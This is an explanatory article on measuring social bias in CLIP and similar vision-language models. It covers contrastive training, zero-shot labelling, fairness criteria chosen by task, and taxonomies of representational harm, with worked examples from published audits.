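# Evaluating Bias in CLIP and Similar Vision-Language Models: Taxonomies, Metrics and Their Limits

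## How CLIP labels images, ranks them and feeds captioning systems

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer-vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare directly, so a photograph of a dog scores higher against the words "a photo of a dog" than against "a photo of a train". CLIP and its successors (CLIP-type models) label images, search image collections from a typed query, and process the images in systems that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

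CLIP-type models pick up social bias from their training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) attributed many of CLIP's social biases to its unfiltered internet training data in the paper that introduced the model, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Evaluating bias in such a model means checking whether its outputs change inappropriately with the gender, race or age of the people pictured. Which changes are inappropriate depends on the task, and the tasks all rely on a single similarity score.

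### Two encoders and one score

A CLIP-type model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and both produce vectors of the same length (512 numbers in one common version of CLIP). The image encoder is usually a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. Names such as ViT-L/14 give the network's size ("L" for large) and the width of a patch in pixels (14).

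Because both kinds of embedding live in the same space, a program can measure how well an image and a text match by the angle between their vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

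Untrained encoders would give meaningless angles. To train them, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, looking for texts that contained one of 500,000 search terms and taking up to 20,000 pairs per term. Training then went in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the program computes the similarity of every image to every text, over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 really occurred together. It adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others. This is contrastive training. For image *i*, with *s* for cosine similarity and α for a multiplier that the model also learns, the quantity to minimise is

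$$-\log \frac{\exp(\alpha\, s_{ii})}{\sum_{j} \exp(\alpha\, s_{ij})}$$

which is small when the image's own text beats the other 32,767. A matching term asks the same of each text with respect to the images, and the loss averages the two.

OpenAI's team first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, the standard image-labelling benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted which words occurred, regardless of order. Switching that baseline to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient. But the contrastive objective only rewards matching a picture with the text that accompanied it. If photographs of women in hospitals come with the word "nurse" more often than photographs of men do, training rewards the encoders for recording that association.

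### Labelling an image

Suppose someone wants to label a photograph of a person in a hospital corridor and gives CLIP three candidate texts. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the image embedding be (0.6, 0.8).

| Text offered | Text embedding | Cosine similarity to the image | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a doctor" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 81% |
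| "a photo of a nurse" | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 16% |
| "a photo of a patient" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 2% |

The label is "doctor", because that text has the highest similarity. The softmax function produces the last column by multiplying each similarity by α (10 in this example), taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. CLIP's own multiplier can reach 100, where a gap of 0.02 between two cosine similarities becomes odds of about seven to one. The percentages can therefore look much more decisive than the underlying similarities.

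The probabilities also depend on the list of labels. Removing "doctor" raises the probability of "nurse" to 88% for the same photograph, although the image embedding and the remaining text embeddings are unchanged.

This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training examples for the task. The best 2021 CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a well-known older network that had learned from the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. Bias tests often use the procedure in its simplest form, a choice between two labels. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) gave the model pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse" and took whichever label scored higher.

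The wording around a label also affects CLIP's accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous, as with "crane", which names both a bird and a machine in ImageNet, and single-word captions were rare in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues therefore put each label into a prompt template, such as "A photo of a {label}.", which by itself raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5 points. An evaluator who changes the template therefore changes the classifier, even though the model's weights stay the same.

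### Ranking images for a query

Retrieval uses the same score to rank images for a given text. The user types a query, and the program computes its similarity to every image in a collection and returns the *k* most similar images in order. This requires no competing labels. The program returns *k* images even if none of them fits the query.

Because search compares images rather than texts, it can disagree with classification about the same photograph. For example, image A might have a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a doctor" and 0.31 to "a photo of a nurse", while image B has 0.28 and 0.25. In classification, the model labels A a nurse and B a doctor, but in a search for doctors, A ranks above B. A bias score from one task therefore can't substitute for a score from the other, even when the model and images are the same.

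Some search systems don't use the text encoder. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026), which compares models for finding a particular product from a photograph of it, uses only the image encoders of several CLIP-type models to compare pictures with pictures.

### Feeding a captioning system

CLIP can score sentences it is given but cannot write them, so a developer who wants captions has to connect its image encoder to a language model. The example that bias researchers have studied is ClipCap (also written CLIP-CAP), which Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021) built from CLIP and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

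A small "mapping network" connects CLIP's image encoder to GPT-2, and CLIP's text encoder is not used. The network takes the image embedding and produces a short sequence of vectors, each the same size as GPT-2's word vectors. These vectors take the place of a text's opening words, and GPT-2 continues from them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on photographs with human-written captions adjusts the mapping network so that GPT-2 assigns high probability to the words in those captions.

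Mokady and colleagues made two versions. One trains only the mapping network, a small transformer, and leaves GPT-2 unchanged. The other uses a simpler mapping network and trains both it and GPT-2. Ali and colleagues chose the second for their bias tests because they found that the first performed poorly on images unlike its training data.

A sample in the ClipCap paper shows why the choice of whether to retrain GPT-2 matters for bias. A human annotator described a picture as a young girl about to blow out a candle. Starting from the same CLIP representation of that picture, the version with a retrained GPT-2 produced "a woman is eating a piece of cake with a candle", while the other produced "a young girl sitting at a table with a cup of cake". One example proves little about either version, but it shows that a word for age or gender in a caption may depend as much on the mapping network,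 the language model or the caption data as on CLIP.

Current multimodal language models, which describe images and answer questions about them, use the same design on a larger scale. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes models in which a CLIP-type encoder turns each tile of an image into 729 vectors, a compression step reduces them to 243, and a small network converts those into input for a language model from the Qwen3 family. These systems pass hundreds of vectors to the language model instead of ClipCap's single vector for the whole image, so a bias test on the single image embedding examines something their language model never receives.

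### Discriminative models and invented labels

Papers on this subject call CLIP a "discriminative" model, meaning that it distinguishes between kinds of data, for example by sorting pictures into cats and dogs. Generative models instead produce synthetic data, such as new images or text. Ali and colleagues point out that the term "discriminative" does not imply prejudice against any group, but they argue that discriminative models can be more insidious than generative ones because organisations may use them to make decisions about individuals, for instance in hiring or medical care.

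CLIP-type models are hard to test because their users write the labels. An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of perhaps a thousand labels, so an auditor can remove the offensive or senseless ones before release and measure error rates on the rest. CLIP has no such list. Radford and colleagues pointed out from the start that you can "roll your own classifier" and the model will return some answer, even if you give it pictures from a department store and ask it to pick out the shoplifters. They also found that the rate of harmful labels in their own tests depended heavily on which other labels were available, so testing a label in advance does not show how often the model will apply it when a user supplies a different list.

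Some labels make no sense for photographs. Ali and colleagues give the example of identifying hard workers from résumé photographs. Given the labels "a photo of a hard worker" and "a photo of a lazy person", CLIP's softmax will divide the probability between them for every face. A portrait doesn't show whether someone works hard, so there are no correct answers against which to measure accuracy. One can still measure whether the label is applied equally often to men and women, but equal rates would not make it a sensible label for a photograph, and a fairness score alone cannot reveal this problem.

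### Whose group, and who says so

A protected attribute is a socially salient category, such as gender, race or age, across which an evaluator compares a model's outputs. The model doesn't need to be given this attribute, but the evaluator needs it for each person in the test images and usually has to rely on someone else's guess about that person.

Third parties assigned the gender and race labels that Ali and colleagues used, sorting the people pictured into two genders and seven racial groups. Ali and colleagues state that the labels do not reflect how those people identify. Radford and colleagues used the same seven race categories, which come from a collection of face photographs called FairFace. They called such categories reductive but kept them to allow comparison with earlier work, and noted that the collection leaves out entire large demographic groups.

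Because a CLIP-type model receives pixels, labels of perceived gender are arguably the right ones for testing whether it responds differently to people who look like women and people who look like men. They are a poor basis for claims about people who *are* women, or about anyone whose gender the annotators misread. People outside the two gender categories do not appear in the results as a group, however the model treats them.

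### The models in use in 2026

Developers would no longer normally choose OpenAI's 2021 CLIP model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 image encoders, including one from OpenAI's CLIP, with three small language models and scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Encoders from the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families took the top places. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) list image search, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation among the other uses of CLIP-type models, and they found 194 public ones to test.

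The core training objective of Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 classifies each image-text pair in a batch separately as a match or not, whereas CLIP's scores each text relative to the others in the batch. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (*SigLIP 2*, 2025) trained it on a Google collection of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, though 90% of the training pairs came from English web pages. Developers use it for zero-shot labelling and retrieval, and very often as the encoder in a multimodal language model.

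Meta has two current model families. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps close to CLIP's original design but changes the data, drawing on web text in more than 300 languages, which suits it to labelling and search outside English. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles video as well as images and comes in separate variants: a core model for labelling and retrieval, one adapted to language models, and one for spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth.

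"DFN-trained" describes a model's training data, not its design. A data filtering network (DFN) is a model that selects image-text pairs from the web that are good enough to train on. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) used one to keep the highest-scoring 15% of 12.8 billion pairs. CLIP models trained on those pairs do well at labelling, retrieval and visual question answering.

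The filtering network was a CLIP model whose training started from OpenAI's 2021 weights. Filtering training data with CLIP is common. The public LAION datasets kept only image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as similar enough, and OpenCLIP, the open reimplementation that Ali and colleagues tested alongside the original, was trained on one of these datasets. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenCLIP's training data was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP.

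The original CLIP remains the usual subject of bias research, partly because its weights are public and new results are easy to compare with old ones. Its scores may not hold for newer model families. Tschannen and colleagues filtered SigLIP 2's training data to reduce gender bias, then measured how far the model departs from an even split when it matches random objects to "men" or "women". For one model size, the departure fell from about 35.5 percentage points in the first SigLIP to 7.3 in SigLIP 2. This is a large change between two models that share an architecture, but the generations differ in many ways besides the filters, so the cause is unclear.

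## Choosing a fairness criterion: three questions about the task

A search for "scientist" that returns nine men and one woman is biased under some definitions but not others. If nine tenths of the scientists in the collection are men, the search has returned men and women at the same rate. A university choosing pictures for a recruitment brochure may still want five of each. An evaluator must decide what a fair result is before measuring how far a model is from it, and Ali and colleagues propose three questions to guide that decision.

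### The questions and the criteria they lead to

The evaluator first asks whether the label concerns people. "Doctor" and "wearing glasses" do, while "oak tree" does not.

The next question is whether people would agree on the label. Ali and colleagues call a label objective if people from a wide range of backgrounds would probably agree on which images it fits, and subjective if they would not. Calling a label objective in this sense is a weaker claim than saying it is true of those images. Their objective labels for people include wearing a necklace, being an adult rather than a child, and appearing alone in the picture.

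The last question is what the results are for. If they inform a decision about the person in the picture, such as whether to hire or treat them, the evaluator wants independence, meaning that the outcome should not depend on the protected attribute (sometimes after accounting for the true label). If they are meant to show the range of people who exist, the evaluator wants diversity, meaning that groups appear in equal numbers whatever their share of the data. A lack of diversity can harm people who are not pictured, since viewers from groups repeatedly left out of images of scientists may conclude that science is not for them.

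The table below gives the resulting criteria. *Y* = 1 means the label truly fits, *Ŷ* = 1 means the model applies it (or returns the image), and *Z* is the person's group. Each equation must hold for every pair of groups *z*₁ and *z*₂.

| Label | Purpose | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| About people, objective | Decide about individuals | Equal opportunity: among people whom the label truly fits, the model recognises the same share of each group | $P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}z_1, Y{=}1) = P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}z_2, Y{=}1)$ |
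| About people, objective | Show the range of people | Correct results contain each group equally often | $P(\hat Y{=}1 \wedge Z{=}z_1 \wedge Y{=}1) = P(\hat Y{=}1 \wedge Z{=}z_2 \wedge Y{=}1)$ |
| About people, subjective | Decide about individuals | Demographic parity: the model applies the label to the same share of each group | $P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}z_1) = P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}z_2)$ |
| About people, subjective | Show the range of people | Results contain each group equally often | $P(\hat Y{=}1 \wedge Z{=}z_1) = P(\hat Y{=}1 \wedge Z{=}z_2)$ |
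| Not about people, objective | Any | Good performance on a standard measure such as accuracy | None |
| Not about people, subjective | Any | Out of scope | None |

Both rows for objective tasks about people also require high performance within each group, because a model that never recognised anyone's glasses would still satisfy the equations. The paper's table gives the correct formula for equal opportunity, but the version in the running text has a misprint that omits the true label from one side.

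*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity as a replacement for demographic parity. It raised two objections to parity, both from earlier work. A lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. Parity also rules out even a perfect predictor if the true outcome is more common in one group. Both objections assume a true label, so they have much less force where there isn't one, which is roughly where Ali and colleagues use demographic parity.

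The difference between the independence and diversity rows comes down to group size:

$$P(\hat Y{=}1 \wedge Z{=}z) = P(\hat Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}z)\; P(Z{=}z)$$

If a model applies a label at equal rates to groups of different sizes, it labels unequal numbers of people. It can therefore satisfy both demographic parity and the diversity criterion only if the groups are the same size or the label goes to nobody. The same holds for the two objective criteria, except that group size counts only the people the label truly fits. The distinction disappears on a balanced test set, and Ali and colleagues say that one simple method scored well on both partly because most of their datasets are roughly balanced. An evaluator can't tell from a good score on such data which criterion the method would meet on an unbalanced collection.

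### Four cases

A program that checks passport photographs might reject any in which the person wears glasses. The label concerns people, nearly everyone agrees on when it applies, and the result affects an individual, so the criterion is equal opportunity. The model should detect glasses equally often on men and women who wear them. It may still label more men than women if more men in the photographs wear glasses.

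This example also exposes a gap in equal opportunity, which covers only people who wear glasses. The applicants with a grievance are those without glasses whose photographs the program rejects. Hardt and colleagues thought of *Y* = 1 as the advantageous outcome, such as a promotion, and in that case it makes sense to look only at the people who deserve it. Where the label brings a penalty, their stricter criterion, equalized odds, fits better because it also requires equal false positive rates. Which error matters depends on the use. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, compare two uses of facial recognition. When police scan a crowd for people with outstanding warrants, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. In a visa compliance check, the danger is a missed match, which makes it look as if the person has broken the rules.

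The second case, from the tests by Ali and colleagues, is a choice between "criminal" and "innocent person". It concerns people, and nobody can tell from a face which label is correct. Since the label would attach to an individual, the criterion is demographic parity, so men and women should receive "criminal" at the same rate, even if their real conviction rates differ.

The recruitment brochure is meant to show a range of people, so the search should return equal numbers of scientists from each group. If the collection records people's occupations, the evaluator counts only the pictures that show scientists. Without such records, the evaluator counts everything the search returns. Either way, a collection with 900 male scientists and 100 female ones should yield ten of each in the top twenty.

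The last case is a search for "beautiful building". Buildings are not people and tastes differ, so the task falls in the cell that Ali and colleagues leave out of scope because data and true labels are lacking. They still think it could cause harm. Such a search might favour Christian churches and omit the buildings of other religions, and they say that labels for sacred places should be respectful. A travel company offering such a search would have to devise its own test, perhaps by treating the religion associated with a building as the protected attribute.

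### Testing for agreement

An evaluator can measure how often annotators agree on a label. Ali and colleagues' glasses and necklace labels come from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators independently mark all 40 attributes on 1,000 of the images. The annotators disagreed about eyeglasses in three images, each showing glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about "attractive" in 377 images and about "high cheekbones" in 512, which is no better than tossing a coin. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement.

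Intuitions about which labels are objective can be wrong. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) sorts the same 40 attributes into objective, semi-subjective and subjective by how open to interpretation they seem. It classes "smiling" as objective and "mouth slightly open" as semi-subjective, but the two annotators disagreed about smiling in 141 images and about the open mouth in only 17.

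Agreement between people also doesn't guarantee that a dataset's labels are right. "Wearing a necklace" narrowly passed the 95% threshold, yet when Wu and colleagues checked 500 images that CelebA labels as showing a necklace, they judged 55.8% of the labels wrong. One likely reason is that the original annotators saw the full picture, while Wu's team saw a version cropped to the face. Equal opportunity compares people for whom *Y* = 1. If half of those people have no visible necklace, a gap between men and women may reflect cropping or careless labelling as much as the model's behaviour.

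Annotators can also agree because they share a prejudice, which is a harder problem. Ali and colleagues concede that objectivity is hard to quantify and that a group of labellers may consistently label data in ways other people would reject. They mention that Microsoft removed an emotion-inference service from its Azure platform after experts pointed to the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are. Even two careful annotators cannot show whether people from other backgrounds would agree with them.

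Suppose a panel of annotators agrees on which faces look "threatening", and marks Black men that way more often than others. The high agreement makes the label look objective, so an evaluator using the taxonomy would choose equal opportunity, and a model that copies the panel exactly would pass. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a criterion "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its target labels without error always satisfies it. By their count, 13 of the 20 fairness metrics in a 2018 review are bias preserving, including equal opportunity. Demographic parity is not, and it would have caught the prejudice here, but the mistaken answer to the agreement question rules it out. To guard against this, an evaluator would need to recruit annotators from several backgrounds and compare agreement between the groups as well as within them.

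### Labels with an answer that the picture does not show

Whether someone is a doctor is a matter of fact that one could check in a medical register, but usually not from a photograph. Ali and colleagues treat "doctor" differently depending on the dataset. For datasets that do not record people's professions, they expect a choice between "doctor" and "nurse" to meet demographic parity, as if the label were subjective. For IdenProf, a collection of photographs sorted into ten professions, they treat a search for doctors as an objective task.

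This is reasonable, since nobody can compute equal opportunity without true labels. But the answer to the second question then depends partly on the evaluator's data, and the choice of criterion can change the verdict. If men in an unlabelled test set are doctors more often than women are, an accurate model will fail demographic parity. The same model could pass equal opportunity if someone added profession labels.

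Several of the other label pairs in the paper have the same problem. The choices between "engineer" and "chef", "convict" and "exoneree", and "muslim" and "atheist" all have factual answers that a face does not reveal. Whether someone is a "genius" has no agreed answer, even for people who know them well. Ali and colleagues treat all of these as subjective tasks and apply demographic parity. The parity requirement would be easier to defend if the evaluator first asked whether the picture contains evidence for the label.

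### Equal rates of a harmful label

A model that labels every face a criminal satisfies demographic parity, as does one that labels half the men and half the women criminals. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a related problem, "levelling down", in which a developer achieves equality by making better-treated groups worse off without helping anyone else. They propose instead setting a limit on harm that applies to each group separately. On Adult, a standard test dataset, the usual way of enforcing parity raised the rate of favourable decisions for women and lowered it for men. Raising the women's rate to match the men's also produced parity without changing the men's rate, but it reduced accuracy more.

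*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) proposes that a fairness intervention must not raise any group's risk of error above its level in the original model. This limit would prevent levelling down, but it gives little protection against the label "criminal", because the original model already applied that label to people without evidence. For a label like this, the only defensible limit on how often the model applies it seems to be zero.

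Recent results from generative models show that a model can treat groups almost equally and still give answers that the evidence doesn't justify. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 face photographs, with multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare. For many of the questions, a face is not enough evidence and the right answer is "Cannot tell". Llama-3.2-Vision chose some other answer 99% of the time on those questions, yet its rates for different groups were only 0.7 percentage points apart, the smallest gap of the eight. In a separate comparison of unfavourable answers, such as "suspect", it had the largest gap, at 6.2 points. But GPT-5.2, which had the smallest gap on that comparison (0.2 points), gave the right kind of answer to only 77% of the multiple-choice questions.

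Khazaie and colleagues score "soundness" alongside parity, meaning that a model should follow evidence stated in the question and abstain when there is none. CLIP always picks one of the texts it is given, so the developer has to add a neutral text or leave "criminal" off the list. An evaluator who reports only a parity score for that label gives the developer no reason to do either.

### Two purposes in one system

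A picture library may serve a designer who wants a varied brochure and a recruiter who wants people to contact. The designer needs equal numbers from each group, while the recruiter's search affects the people it finds and should select from each group at the same rate. When the groups differ in size, no single ranking can meet both requirements. Ali and colleagues accept that a model cannot satisfy all their metrics at once, because the right metric depends on the purpose as well as on the label. The evaluator can test each use separately, but a single fairness score for the whole library would hide the conflict between them.

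Equal numbers are also only one definition of good representation. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024) compare it with proportional representation, in which results match the make-up of a reference population. They cite a 2015 finding that women made up 10% of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO", when 28% of chief executives in the United States were women. The target for those 100 results would be 28 women under proportional representation and 50 under equal representation. Proportional representation requires choosing a reference population, and any bias in that population carries over into the target.

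Results can be balanced on gender and on race separately and still leave out a combination of the two. Ten results with five women and five Black people might include no Black women. An evaluator can treat each combination of gender and race as its own group, but two genders and seven racial categories already make fourteen groups, so ten results can't include them all. Oesterling and colleagues instead choose a set of overlapping groups and measure the largest gap between any group's share of the results and its share of the reference population.

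### The value judgement in a metric

Ali and colleagues call their scheme coarse and say that it excludes many potential harms, but their broader argument does not depend on its details. Different answers to the three questions lead to different metrics, so anyone who picks a metric has answered the questions, knowingly or not. They conclude that many papers proposing fairness methods for these models enforce "unexamined value judgments" about ideal behaviour. For instance, measuring only whether groups appear in equal numbers in search results assumes that the purpose is to show a range of people.

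*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes some of these judgements. Choosing demographic parity to distribute a benefit assumes that whether people deserve it does not depend on their recorded true label, while choosing equalized odds assumes that the status quo behind those labels is acceptable.

Wachter and colleagues offer an alternative checklist based on the decision and the law. Its questions are whether the metric serves only to diagnose disparity, whether the field has a history of unacceptable inequality, and whether the law aims at formal equality (treating like cases alike) or substantive equality (correcting for existing disadvantage). They read EU law as aiming at substantive equality, so for decisions about individuals in an unequal field under that law, they recommend a metric that is not bias preserving. The checklist and the taxonomy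 can therefore lead to different metrics, even though Chris Russell co-wrote both. For a hiring tool with reliable records of who is a qualified engineer, the taxonomy leads to equal opportunity, while the checklist leads to demographic parity or a version of it that conditions on some other factor the employer can justify.

For diagnosis, the checklist allows both kinds of metric and recommends testing as broadly as possible. This suits most evaluations of CLIP, which take place before anyone has made decisions about people. An evaluator with true labels can report both equal opportunity and demographic parity and say which one the intended use calls for.

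Writing down the reasons for choosing a definition also helps developers explain the choice to users. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, present this as an advantage of their "Fairness Compass", another step-by-step tool for choosing a definition. Such a record does not settle whether a system is lawful, because European courts have discretion to weigh the specifics of each case, and a judge may reject a choice that followed every step of the procedure.

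## Other classifications of bias: by harm, by stereotype and by statistical pattern

The three-question taxonomy helps an evaluator choose which rates to compare, but it is less useful for choosing which words to test or for describing the harm when a model fails a test. Other researchers classify bias by the harm to a group, by the stereotype or by the kind of error. Their classifications can lead to different tests of the same model, and sometimes to opposite remedies.

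### Injuries to a group

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, study image tagging, in which software labels photographs with words for people to read, for instance in photo search or in descriptions for blind users. They separate allocational harms, which unfairly deny a group access to things like jobs or loans, from representational harms, which lower a group's standing by changing how people see it. They think image tagging is more prone to representational harms, of which they describe four types.

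| Harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | The system treats a social group as natural and fixed | A classifier assumes that there are two genders and that appearance reveals them |
| Stereotyping | The system repeats an over-general belief about a group | It tags female doctors as nurses |
| Demeaning | The system presents a group as less worthy of respect | It tags a religious group's wedding clothing as a costume |
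| Erasing | The system fails to recognise a group or something central to its identity | It has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah |

Software can also deny people the chance to identify themselves, by assigning them a gender or race without asking. Katzman and colleagues treat this as a harm to the individual that can lead to any of the four group harms. A companion study of captions, *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022), counts it as a fifth type.

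Katzman and colleagues sort existing measurements into five approaches: whether a problematic tag occurs, how tags are spread across groups, how accurate they are for each group, whether they change when only the person's appearance changes, and what the model's internal representations contain. Each approach can detect all four harms in their typology. A gap between men and women in how often a tag is applied therefore doesn't show which harm is involved, and the evaluator has to state which one it is.

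*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues at Meta, 2022) proposes a shorter list of three indicators, covering harms that public datasets already allowed researchers to test. The first is the share of photographs that receive a harmful label, calculated separately for each gender, age group and skin tone. A photograph counts if any of the model's top five labels is a listed animal or crime term and passes a confidence threshold. The second tests whether a model recognises household objects equally well in homes around the world. It averages the results within each home first, because the photographs come from only 289 households and pictures from the same home look alike. The third takes a photograph of a face, finds the most similar faces in another collection, and counts how many share its gender.

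None of the three needs a text prompt, so they work for any image encoder. Goyal and colleagues tried them on models other than CLIP. Recognition of household objects was about 25 percentage points worse in low-income homes than in high-income ones. In the face search, their best encoder returned faces of the same gender about 95% of the time for men of either skin tone and for lighter-skinned women, but only about 85% of the time for darker-skinned women.

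The face search also shows a disagreement about what counts as bias. An encoder scores highly if it places faces of the same gender close together, but Katzman and colleagues list this, in a system not meant to assign gender, as possible evidence of reification. Removing all trace of gender from the embeddings would close the gap between groups in the face search, but only by reducing every group's score to chance, about 50%.

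### Stereotypes as a list of words

The Social Bias Implications Taxonomy (So-B-IT) is a list of 374 words that someone might unfairly associate with a group. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* to cover more stereotypes than earlier tests, which used short lists, often about crime. Four of its categories are based on areas where public agencies use or might use AI: criminal justice, education and wealth, healthcare, and occupation. The other five are appearance, behaviour, portrayal in the media, politics and religion. The abstract gives the total as ten, and the results include a tenth category, "Stereotyping", with words such as "redneck" and "geek" that do not appear in the published word table.

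Hamidieh and colleagues filled the categories with words from earlier bias tests, selecting by hand those they thought could harm a racial or gender group. They then asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for more and kept about 40% of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and skewed towards Western concerns.

The test puts each word into a prompt template, such as "a photo of a terrorist", and retrieves the 100 most similar faces from FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers from each group. The evaluator then counts the race and gender of the people returned. A second measure uses the whole collection. For a caption *c* and a group *G*, with *d* for cosine similarity and *D* for all the faces, the association score is

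$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{g \in G}\, d(c,g) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{g \notin G}\, d(c,g)}{\operatorname{std}_{u \in D}\, d(c,u)}$$

A score of 1 means that the group's faces are, on average, one standard deviation closer to the caption than everyone else's.

CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men for "terrorist". In OpenCLIP, the word's association score for Middle Eastern people was 1.05. The highest-scoring crime word was "felon" for Black people (0.37), "psychopath" for White people (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino people (0.20). Every group has a highest-scoring word, even in a model with negligible bias, so these pairings mean little without their scores. The score linking "terrorist" to Middle Eastern people is nearly three times the next highest of the four.

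Counting race and gender together also revealed patterns that separate counts would obscure. More than half the faces OpenCLIP returned for "homemaker" belonged to Indian women. A version of CLIP that other researchers had debiased for gender was the most racially biased of the four models tested, and it associated "terrorist" even more strongly with Middle Eastern men than the original CLIP did. But the two models also use different patch sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing.

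### Tracing an association to the training data

Hamidieh and colleagues looked for the source of these associations in the public LAION-400M dataset. For each of seven occupation words, they found the captions that also contained a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of these captions for "nurse" and male in 74% for "CEO". This supports a link between the data and the occupational stereotypes, but the search did not cover race or the word "terrorist". The OpenCLIP model in their audit was also trained on a different, larger LAION dataset.

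Captions often don't mention the gender or race of the person pictured, so a better test examines the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find almost 200 million people in the collection and label their perceived gender and race. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. How often each gender appeared with a term in the training data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. That figure covers only gender, so how much of the "terrorist" association comes from the data remains unmeasured. The labels also come from a fine-tuned SigLIP, itself a CLIP-type model, though it agreed with human annotators about race nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

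Counting words in captions can also miss an association. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, tested SteerViT, an image encoder that takes a text prompt and highlights the matching part of a picture. When shown four people of different races, it picked out the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupations. But "criminal", "thief" and "terrorist" appear in none of the 2.3 million phrases used to train its text-steering layers. The frozen text encoder that supplies those layers also did not place crime words closer to "Black" than it placed occupations.

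### Unequal accuracy and unfounded association

Bias can follow two statistical patterns. A performance disparity occurs when a model does worse for one group on a task that has correct answers, as with the household objects from poorer homes. A spurious association occurs when a model links a group to an output without any basis in the image.

Evaluators need to check for both, as tests of SteerViT show. When Azizi and colleagues tested it on one person at a time, it recognised gender correctly 94–99% of the time for every race, so an accuracy test would have revealed few problems. But when they showed it four women of different races and asked for "the man", it chose the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

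When a task has correct answers, a spurious association can cause a performance disparity. In one standard test, a model sorts CelebA's celebrity photographs into blond and not blond. Few of the blond celebrities are men, and a model that associates blond hair with women will tend to label blond men as not blond. Evaluators therefore often report worst-group accuracy, here the lowest accuracy among blond men, blond women, other men and other women.

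A larger model does not reliably solve this. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of their image encoder. The larger ones were more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but had lower worst-group accuracy on the hair test in 16 of them. Across all 194 models, those with more training data tended to score better on the hair test. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, more data also improved results on household objects, especially for poorer homes.

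### One search under every scheme

Suppose a user searches for "terrorist" in a collection the size of FairFace, with 108,501 faces split equally among seven racial groups and two genders. Nothing in the collection indicates that anyone is a terrorist, but the system returns 100 faces, all of Middle Eastern men.

Under the three-question taxonomy, this is a subjective label about people, so the search should return the same share of each group. In this balanced collection, that means about seven faces from each combination of race and gender. So-B-IT has the same target.

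The harmful-label indicator, by contrast, counts every returned face as an error, whatever its group, so the ideal number is zero. The evaluator would first have to add "terrorist" to its list of labels, because Goyal and colleagues took only one crime label, "prison", from ImageNet's categories.

Under Katzman and colleagues' typology, the problem can be classified as stereotyping, because all the faces belong to one group, or as demeaning, which would apply even if there were only one face.

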